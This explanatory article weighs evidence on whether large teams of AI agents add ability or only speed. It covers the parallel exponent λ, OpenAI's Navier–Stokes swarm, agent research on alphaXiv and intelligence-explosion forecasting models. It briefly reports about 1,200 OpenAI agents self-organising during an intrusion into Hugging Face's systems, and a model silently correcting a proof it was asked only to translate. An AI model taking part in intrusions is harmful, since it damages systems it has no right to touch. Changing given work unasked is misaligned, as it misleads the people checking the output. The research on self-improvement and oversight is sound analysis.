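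The Chinese company Moonshot AI published an earlier attempt in January 2026. It trained Kimi K2.5 to split up a job and direct up to 100 subagents, and reported that this cut completion times by a factor of up to 4.5. On BrowseComp, the team of agents scored 78.4 per cent, compared with 74.9 per cent for a single agent that managed its own limited memory. The parallel exponent λ was about 0.33 if the fastest run used all 100 subagents, and higher if it used fewer. The figures of 100 subagents and a 4.5-fold speedup are the company's own best cases.

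Anthropic reported a gain of similar size for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, where the best single agent scored 83.7 per cent and a team scored 86.6 per cent. The team made about a sixth fewer errors than the single agent. Because one agent already scores 84 per cent, the test leaves little room to measure how much a hundred agents could improve on it.

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model, gives a fuller comparison of teams of 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents. According to Understanding AI, the largest improvement came between one agent and ten, and the gains beyond that were much smaller. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when given more time.

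Adding agents beyond ten mainly made the work faster. A hundred agents use 200 agent-hours in two hours, while ten agents take 20 hours to use the same amount. If ten agents match the larger team's two-hour result in less than 20 hours, the larger team has wasted some of its work.

The result has two weaknesses as evidence about ability. Any test has a maximum score, so teams of different sizes will look alike once they all get near it, even if one of them could do better on harder problems. The result also does not show whether one agent could catch up with ten, as a team of ten did with a hundred. The step from one agent to ten matters most because it produced the largest gain.

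Researchers from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley examined that step in a paper released on 17 September 2026. They compared several arrangements of cooperating agents with single agents that had ample time and resources. Understanding AI reports that the teams still scored higher on certain tests. On one task, only the team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where an agent could check its progress.

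This is the best evidence so far that a team can do something its members cannot do alone. However, it covers only a few tests and includes only one task that a solo agent failed to finish. A solo agent can fail to finish because the problem is beyond it or because it lost track of its work after many hours. Better note-taking tools might fix the second problem.

### Ord's estimate of λ

Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher who had calculated the cost of halving a network's error, has estimated λ for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Understanding AI, he puts it between 0.5 and 0.7. He starts from the economists' observation that more workers can finish a job sooner, but usually spend more hours on it in total. If N copies work N^λ times as fast as one, then

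Total agent-hours = Agent-hours for one copy × N^(1−λ)

Two timings are enough to calculate the exponent:

λ = ln(time with one copy / time with N copies) / ln N

For example, if 16 agents finish in a quarter of the time one agent needs, λ is ln 4 / ln 16, or 0.5. If they finish in a seventh of the time, it is about 0.7. The table extends both values to larger teams.

| Copies | Speed at λ = 0.5 | Speed at λ = 0.7 | Total agent-hours at λ = 0.5 | Total agent-hours at λ = 0.7 |
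|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 5 times | 3.2 times | 2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 25 times | 10 times | 4 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 630 times | 100 times | 16 times |
| A million | 1,000 times | 16,000 times | 1,000 times | 63 times |
| A trillion | A million times | 250 million times | A million times | 4,000 times |

A job that takes one copy a year would take a million copies about nine hours if λ is 0.5, and just over half an hour if λ is 0.7. This modest uncertainty about λ therefore changes the estimated time for a million copies by a factor of about sixteen.

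Ord notes that his range is consistent with economists' estimates for human teams. It is at the optimistic end of some of them, such as Kortum's for patents. Teams of copies may improve as companies train them to cooperate. Understanding AI adds that AI research could suit teams better than Ord's range implies, because it is a long task with many chances to check progress.

The table's rows for large numbers of copies assume that λ stays constant, which small trials cannot confirm. If ten agents finish a job four times as fast as one, λ is 0.6, and a power law gives a million agents a speed-up of about 4,000. Amdahl's law also fits that measurement, but it limits the speed-up to six. Ord's estimate is therefore much weaker evidence about a million copies than about teams of the sizes people have run.

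### Speed or ability

Kurzweil expected more recognisers to bring new kinds of ability, and a high λ alone would not produce them. The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents are useful mainly for speed. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as teams grow, and may stop altogether. He wishes there were more data, and expects to revise his view as new results come in.

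A simple argument supports him. One machine can imitate a whole team by playing each agent in turn, storing every agent's notes and delivering the messages between them. Given enough time and storage, a single copy can therefore do whatever a team can do, though more slowly, as long as it organises the work in the same way. This is clearest when the agents make separate tries at a problem, because a thousand tries succeed just as often one after another as they do at the same time.

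The solo agents in these experiments do not organise their work like a team. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job a solo agent has to summarise or drop much of what it did earlier. In a team, each agent can keep the full record of its own part. An agent that checks another agent's program may also spot mistakes more easily, because it starts without the reasoning that led to them.

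This would explain how the Microsoft and Berkeley teams could beat solo agents that had plenty of time. It would also mean that their advantage came from dividing up memory and responsibility, which may need only a handful of agents. A fair test would give one copy the same division of work, with separate notes for each role, and let it play all the roles in turn. If it matched the team, the extra copies had only made the work faster. If it still failed, something else would have to explain the team's advantage, perhaps the different models or tools its members used.

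Noam Brown's account of OpenAI's attempt to solve the Navier–Stokes problem with 10,000 agents is consistent with Naam's view. Brown gave teamwork less than a tenth of the credit and said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, though OpenAI had not tested this because of the cost.

The distinction between speed and ability matters less when there is a deadline. A defender who needs a month to find a weakness in a bank's software has failed if an attacker finds it in a day. A thousand copies that find it in an hour have an ability that one copy lacks, even if one copy would eventually find it too.

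A developer can also turn speed into ability by training the model on solutions that its copies have found. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models solved as many problems or more when given many tries. The training had mostly made the models more likely to find solutions that they could already find occasionally. Later that year, NVIDIA researchers reported that longer training could also produce solutions that the original model did not find in many tries, so how far this method can go is still in dispute.

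AI research is the most important case because its product is a better model. A team of agents that experiments with training methods does not become more capable itself, but its successor model may. Experiments still take time to run, however many agents design them. Noam Brown does not expect teams to make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, though he did not rule out a threefold gain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures also did not show that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work.

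## Observation of deployed swarms

The largest swarms so far have worked on real problems rather than in controlled tests. Some of their results are impressive, but companies rarely repeat the work with fewer agents, so it is hard to tell how much the number of agents mattered.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000, each worth $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The agents found a flow that breaks down, a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up, while a smooth outside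 force acts on the fluid.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the work went as follows.

1. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems, using an unreleased model.
2. They gave separate groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes question. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others looked for one that breaks down. Agents could send messages within their own group.
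3. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours.
4. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution.
5. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had received this help.
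6. That group finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to produce a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof.

OpenAI's account does not explain how the 10,000 agents divided the work, but its totals give some idea. The agents sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents produced all of this, each sent an average of 270 messages and wrote 13 million tokens. They cannot have read every message, because at 100 tokens per message, each agent would have had to read 270 million tokens, about twenty times as many as it wrote.

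Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". That fits the programmer Simon Willison's estimate that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

### What did 10,000 agents add?

According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown thinks that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well and that the success was mostly due to the model. Nobody can check this because OpenAI never ran a smaller group.

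The table shows how long smaller groups would have needed at different values of λ. It assumes that all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours and that a smaller group could have solved the problem at all. The values 0.5 and 0.7 are the ends of Toby Ord's range for teams of an earlier OpenAI model.

| Agents | Time at λ = 0.5 | Time at λ = 0.7 | Time at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.7 days | 3.7 days | 3.7 days |
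| 1,000 | 12 days | 18 days | 37 days |
| 100 | 37 days | 92 days | 1 year |
| 1 | 1 year | 6 years | 100 years |

Brown may have meant that 1,000 agents would probably have found a proof too, and that fits any column. If he meant that they would have been nearly as fast, λ must have been much lower by then. For example, if 1,000 agents had finished in five days, λ for the last tenfold increase in agents would have been about 0.13.

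The run is also poor evidence about the effect of the number of agents because the researchers switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through, chose which problem to concentrate on, and passed ideas between groups. Any of these could have affected the results more than the last 9,000 agents did.

The agents also built on a strategy by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the pair combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions, or "layers", into one that breaks down. The one remaining flaw in their method was that combining the layers could make the outside force too irregular to satisfy the prize rules. The swarm found a way to keep the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba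 and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

The closest thing to a comparison is the work behind the rumour, by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had spent most of a year on related problems with the help of several companies' models, and by 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that on 20 November they posted a paper claiming that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. Nobody outside their team had yet confirmed that it proves the right statement. If it holds up, two mathematicians with AI tools will have reached a comparable result, though it took them much longer and they have not said how many agents they used.

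Even this comparison may be contaminated. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from the pair's work using OpenAI's products. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released, and that nobody accessed specific user data. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out.

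It is also unclear how often such a swarm would succeed. More than half of the 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the announcement reports a solution to only one of these, the Euler problem. The researchers abandoned the other Millennium problems early to concentrate on the most promising one, so their failure to solve the others is little evidence of a low success rate.

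### Does the proof hold?

Lean confirms that a piece of code proves the statement at the top of the file. People still have to check that the statement matches the real problem and, if they want to rely on the written proof, that the code follows it.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that Lean can accept a model's translation of a proof even when the original proof is wrong. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a cubic equation, with a proof that got the factors wrong, and asked it to translate that proof into Lean. The model corrected the factors without being asked and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted.

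Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. At one point the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five, which makes the code's result weaker. At another, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. They claim that the Lean check cannot confirm the written proof, but not that the proof is wrong.

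Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that by early November Hansen thought the Lean code did contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but mathematicians were still working through the written argument two months after a swarm had produced it in less than four days.

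### More activity than output

AI companies also use large numbers of agents for their everyday work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at a time on its internal platform. That is well under 1 per cent of the number a gigawatt data centre could run with a model the size of Kimi K2.6, so something other than hardware supply probably determines how many agents the company uses. The figure does not measure what the agents achieve.

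OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison of agents' work with its results. By Naam's reading, the company used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments, so the number of tokens per experiment rose about 78-fold. If we treat tokens as workers and experiments as output, λ is ln 1.6 / ln 124, or about 0.1, far below Ord's range.

This probably makes the return look worse than it is. Researchers may have used the extra tokens to analyse results, let each agent think for longer, or choose better experiments, one of which can be as useful as ten poor ones. The number of experiments may also depend on how many chips are available, in which case extra agents could not raise it much. Naam adds that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had led people to expect, so researchers' time may have been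 scarce too.

Something similar happens in the wider software industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Before a program is released, somebody has to test it, fit it together with other code and decide that it is ready. Downloads also depend on whether anyone wants another program. Faster coding does little to help with any of this.

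### Where agents wait

In an experiment from 5 to 13 November 2026, the company Hugging Face had agents build a chatbot together. They exchanged about 175,000 messages and merged about 8,500 changes into the shared project, which is roughly 21 messages per change. Agents lost time waiting for their tools rather than for the model.

Slow tools limit how much a faster model can help. If agents spend three-quarters of their time waiting for tools, even a model that answered instantly would make the work only a third faster. Adding agents that share the same tools does not help either once those tools are fully used. If a server can run 100 tests an hour and every agent needs one test an hour, the 101st agent only makes the queue longer. This limit is easier to raise than one caused by steps that depend on each other, because the operator could buy more servers.

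Each change also creates work for the other agents. Agents merged 8,500 changes in nine days, or one about every 90 seconds, so an agent that worked on its own part for an hour would find about 40 changes to the project when it finished. Most would not affect its work, but it would have to find out which ones did. In Gunther's scalability law, κ represents this work of keeping the agents consistent with each other.

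Kashif Rasul and colleagues' *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a Hugging Face guide, calls multi-agent systems "hard to get working" because adding agents changes the budget, the complexity of the whole system and what each agent has to read.

Agents can also organise themselves. According to Willison, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Understanding AI reports that hundreds of them divided up work without being told to.

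Left to themselves, however, agents can spend too much time on organisation. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* describes a trial in which 50 agents had three hours to build a civilisation in Minecraft. After zombies killed many of them on the first night, the agents became cautious and abandoned many of their ambitious plans. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to put one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat. The researchers said this resembled what they had seen with coding agents. This is only an anecdote from a game, but a person working alone would not have had to assign the task to anyone.

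### Familiar ideas

Large groups can also waste effort by duplicating work. OpenAI tried to avoid this by giving its groups different versions of the problem and encouraging them to try different approaches. A larger experiment in research let agents choose for themselves.

From 19 August to 12 November 2026, 936 agents from 35 laboratories did research on AI and published it on alphaXiv, a website for discussing papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. People chose the broad themes and set the budgets, while the agents chose the hypotheses and designed the experiments. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that each agent typically led one study from start to finish. The agents exchanged about 9,500 messages in 12 weeks, or about ten each, so they worked more like separate researchers than like one swarm.

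Unlike the Navier–Stokes run, this experiment had a comparison group, but it was made up of recent human preprints rather than papers from a smaller group of agents. Two AI judges scored 202 of the agents' papers and similar human preprints without knowing which were which. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the average scores out of ten in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026).

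| Quality | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims that match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The judges may have overrated rigour, because AI judges could favour the way AI systems write and because a careful tone is easier to see in a manuscript than a careful experiment. The gap in novelty looks small on this scale but is much larger in the share of papers that introduced a new method, concept or problem, which was 89 per cent for the human papers and 20 per cent for the agents' papers.

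The agents covered about as wide a range of topics as people did, but without human direction they clustered around small open models and slight variations on existing tests. We would expect this if many copies tended toward the same ideas, but the study cannot confirm that explanation. A single agent might have chosen equally familiar topics, and the comparison does not show whether novelty fell as more agents joined.

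### Who checks the output?

In the alphaXiv experiment, agents reviewed one another's work. Reviewers who read only the text overlooked errors in the code and let authors overstate what their negative results showed. In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal whose agent reviewers also ran the code and data, and they caught flaws that text-only reviewers had missed. Agents also often corrected their own claims in public. Better checking therefore came from tools and procedures rather than simply from having more agents. People still had to go through the 936 studies to decide which deserved attention.

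Computers can do more of the checking in mathematics, but people may still need weeks to do their part. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved part of another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. OpenAI has not said whether the model worked as a swarm. Five outside physicists took until 10 November to satisfy themselves that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, matched the problem. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages, and the committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

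The committee's task was far smaller than reading the whole proof, because Lean had already checked the individual steps. Even so, mathematicians at a meeting in London in October complained that companies had flooded the field with papers that people could hardly follow. If experts can examine only a few such results a month, doubling the number of agents will mostly increase the number of results waiting for review.

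Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Rerunning code can reveal a programming error, but not whether the experiment was worth doing. The alphaXiv researchers expect stronger models to remove many coding errors, while people are still needed to choose original questions and draw lasting conclusions.

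## Forecasting models: how the number of copies enters predictions

Any forecast that more machine minds will lead to more powerful AI depends on an assumption about what the extra minds add. Older forecasts leave this assumption unstated and treat total computing power as a measure of intelligence. Recent growth models express it as a number, λ, whose value can be disputed.

### Kurzweil's dates

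In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by 2029. He also predicted a "singularity", a profound and disruptive expansion of human capability, in about 2045, and later described it as a millionfold expansion of intelligence. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his argument for the 2045 date.

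1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world will spend about $10^12 a year on computing by then, so each year it will add at least 10^26 calculations per second.
3. All living human brains together also run at about 10^26. The world will therefore add one humanity's worth of computing every year.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, and each year's new computers will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
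5. The change in the early 2030s is too small to count as a singularity, but the one in the 2040s is large enough.

The first half of the hardware forecast has held up well. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s, which together can perform about 2 × 10^22 operations per second. If that total keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 a year, it will reach 10^26 between 2033 and 2035.

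The step from hardware to intelligence is much weaker. AI Impacts could not see why a billion times human capacity should mark the singularity when matching human capacity does not. Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and pointed out that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. AI Impacts notes that he never worked out whether this would produce the software in time. The argument also does not account for diminishing returns. At λ = 0.5, a billion times the computing gives about 32,000 times the output.

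The 2029 date is safer because one capable machine would be enough to meet it. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's bet on the date has stricter rules, which require two-hour interviews.

### A country of geniuses

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of AI minds, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner across many fields and much faster than a person. Naam points out that the intelligence of each mind is crucial to the premise, and Amodei does not claim that a million ordinary minds would add up to a genius.

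He does not expect progress to rise in proportion to numbers either. He predicted that such a country could fit 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10, a speed-up of only about tenfold, because experiments and institutions would still take time. If there were a thousand times as many AI minds as there are biologists today, a λ of 0.33 would be enough to produce that speed-up.

The size of the country is the easier part to defend. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers OpenAI could run if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. The company can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing 10^13 by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, an estimate the paper says could be off by a factor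 of ten either way. This is close to the 25 million copies that a one-gigawatt site could run.

Other forecasts start from smaller numbers. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought told Transformer, for *When AI starts writing itself*, that perhaps only a few dozen top researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. He said that having millions of equally good copies would be like going from one family to the population of New York. But if a few dozen people out of thousands make most of the difference, the number of researchers is not a good measure of research effort, and getting one copy up to their level matters more than adding another million copies.

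### A model with two exponents

Most of the current debate uses a model from the economics of innovation. Let A be the level of AI software, measured for example by how little compute it needs to reach a given ability. Let L be the amount of research labour. Then

Growth rate of A = k × L^λ / A^δ

Here k is a constant and λ is the parallel exponent. The difficulty exponent δ sets how much harder each further improvement becomes.

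With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises. Under full automation, however, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−δ), and progress accelerates only if λ is greater than δ. Economists usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/δ.

The table uses an illustrative δ of 0.8 and an assumed 4.5 months for the first doubling of A, a recent estimate of how long AI training efficiency takes to double.

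| λ | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% shorter | 2.2 years |
| 0.8 | The same | 3.8 years |
| 0.6 | 15% longer | 7.6 years |

At λ = 1, the shrinking doubling times add up to less than three years, even if there are infinitely many. Software can't become infinitely good, so the model must fail before then. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* therefore assumes that efficiency could improve by at most 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation, which equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

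In the model, every improvement also feeds back into research immediately. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth cannot become infinite at a fixed date unless the time between generations of AI rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each generation takes a month, and the monthly gains are twofold, fourfold, eightfold and so on. Growth would be far faster than exponential, but the total gain after a year would still be finite, at about 3 × 10^23. Real training runs can take three months or more.

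Even a loop that fades can begin with a large burst. Suppose δ is 0.8 and a company with 2,000 human researchers becomes able to run the equivalent of 20 million, a 10,000-fold jump in L. At λ = 0.6, progress would become about 250 times as fast, then slow down, returning to its old pace only once A had grown by a factor of 10^12. At λ = 0.1, progress would become 2.5 times as fast, and the gain would disappear once A had grown 3.7-fold. The size of λ therefore matters a great deal even when λ is below δ. Gradual automation and a shortage of chips for experiments would make both bursts smaller.

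### Why 2.6-fold?

The disputed forecasts use quite different values of λ. Forethought's 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even on a fixed stock of hardware. Naam takes an illustration from it in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so λ is 1.

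Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, use a higher value. Their supplement gives λ = 1.40 and δ = 1.01. As Naam reports, they assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast (2^1.40 ≈ 2.6). They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast as it is now about 17 months after full automation.

A λ above 1 means that each researcher achieves more because there are more of them. During those 17 months, the number of AI researchers would grow about 370-fold, and each would contribute about ten times as much as at the start. That is hard to reconcile with the warning in the paper's main text that researchers may duplicate one another's work.

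Chan and colleagues' figure is the average of three estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. In that paper, Ho and Whitfill compared the past growth of software efficiency in three fields of AI with the number of people publishing in them. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to extra researchers in the fit may have come from the extra chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias r upwards. Using the number of authors to measure research effort could bias it either way.

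The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of them include values at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill say that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

Historical data give a clearer estimate of r than of λ or δ alone. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates. A critic who thinks λ is too high for human researchers must then lower δ as well to keep the model consistent with past data. The table shows how different corrections affect Chan and colleagues' calculation.

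| λ | δ | r | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.39 | 37 months |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | Never, as the pace hardly changes |
| 0.60 | 1.01 | 0.59 | Never, as each doubling takes a third longer |

If λ was always lower than the fit suggested, for people as well as machines, the explosion still happens, but more slowly (second and third rows). If people parallelised as well as the fit suggests but copies do not, the explosion disappears (last two rows). A low λ measured on teams of AI agents is therefore strong evidence against an explosion only if copies work together less well than human researchers have in the past. Naam does not show that they do, and Toby Ord's range of 0.5 to 0.7 for agent teams was consistent with economists' figures for people.

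### How much research can happen at once?

All these calculations keep λ constant however many researchers there are. The economist Phil Trammell thinks this is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), he imagines a robot factory trying to double its productivity. It would not succeed within ten minutes, however many engineers joined the project, because they would have to go through several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements.

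An accurate simulator of the production line would let the factory's engineers run many tests at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as another example. In his model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them at the same time. The ordinary growth model applies until the number of researchers reaches the ceiling set by this technology, after which extra researchers add nothing.

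What happens after automation then depends on how fast the ceiling rises.

| Growth of parallelisation technology | Result, if the ordinary model predicts an explosion |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs | The explosion goes ahead as predicted |
| Slower than research inputs but faster than the technology they are improving | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Possibly faster progress, but no lasting acceleration |

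Trammell argues that no company could have enough chips to try everything at once. A model with ten trillion weights of one bit each has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Just storing them all with today's technology would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and good choices depend on earlier results.

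He expects automation to bring a large one-off improvement, because AI researchers can share code and experiment logs and don't need years of training. Their shared biases are currently a disadvantage, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, since networks are easier to alter than brains.

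Trammell does not estimate how fast the ceiling is rising, and says that hardly anyone has studied it. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Repeating this with better coordination tools would show whether the ceiling moves. The period is fixed because a long experiment would also measure the growing difficulty of the problem, mixing δ with λ.

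### Naam's objection

Naam argues that existing experiments count against the models. His October 2026 essay plots the measured gains from parallel agents on hard problems alongside the gains the forecasts assume. The measured curves are well below the assumed ones at 100 agents, and orders of magnitude below when he extrapolates them to a billion. He thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic or even weaker returns.

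Logarithmic returns would stop the feedback loop. If research speed rises with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers, going from one million researchers to two million speeds up research by 5 per cent. But if δ is 0.8, the doubling of software efficiency that made the extra million possible also makes further improvements 74 per cent harder to find.

However, most of the experiments measure test scores, and these can rise logarithmically even when λ is 1. Suppose 10 per cent of a test's problems take between 1 and 10 agent-hours, another 10 per cent take between 10 and 100, and so on. If λ is 1, so that a team's speed is proportional to its size, then in one hour ten agents score 10 percentage points more than one agent, and a hundred score 20 points more. If λ were 0.5, each tenfold increase in agents would add 5 points, and the curve would have the same shape. Estimating λ from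 such a curve therefore requires knowing how hard the problems are.

A curve that flattens while many solvable problems remain is better evidence for Naam's view. Direct measures of research output are too, such as the rough λ of 0.1 from OpenAI's token and experiment counts, though that figure is probably too low. A test score also measures how often agents solve problems that somebody else chose. Naam expects self-improvement to need conceptual breakthroughs, which many agents testing variations on a known design may not produce.

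His other weak point is that λ may change. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* contrasts the rigid hierarchies that OpenAI was still showing developers in 2025 with its newer agents, which set up their own structures to suit the task. Results from 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to agents trained to cooperate. But a better model that raised λ from 0.5 to 0.7 would not remove Trammell's ceiling, and training agents to cooperate might also make them more prone to groupthink.

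### Is the loop strong enough?

A company can also try to measure the whole feedback loop without finding λ first. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human labour or training compute. They break the loop into three links and multiply the strengths of those links. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

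- **From research effort to better algorithms.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips that produce it. The strength is therefore about 1.
- **From better algorithms to more capable models.** Each 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which gives a strength of 6.5 per point.
- **From more capable models to research effort.** Nobody has measured this link well.

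The product exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than about 15 per cent (1/6.5). Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. That is below 15 per cent, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain. A survey of technical workers by the research organisation METR gave gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or about 2 to 4 per cent per point. To reach 15 per cent, the loop would have to be 3.5 to 7 times as strong. Naam, in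 *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, puts the shortfall at 5 to 10 times.

The 15 per cent threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year once every stage of training is included. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, the strength of the first link is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But AI companies have recently been spending much more compute on AI researchers, and if research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, the threshold is higher. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising.

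Their framework uses older estimates to make a rough conversion between quality and numbers, treating one more point on the index as equivalent to about 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the previous model. If that is right, the loop could sustain itself only once the cost of running AI researchers made up between half and all of a company's research spending. No company publishes that share, and outsiders may find such things harder to measure in future. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026), 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep more of their most advanced coding and research systems for internal use.

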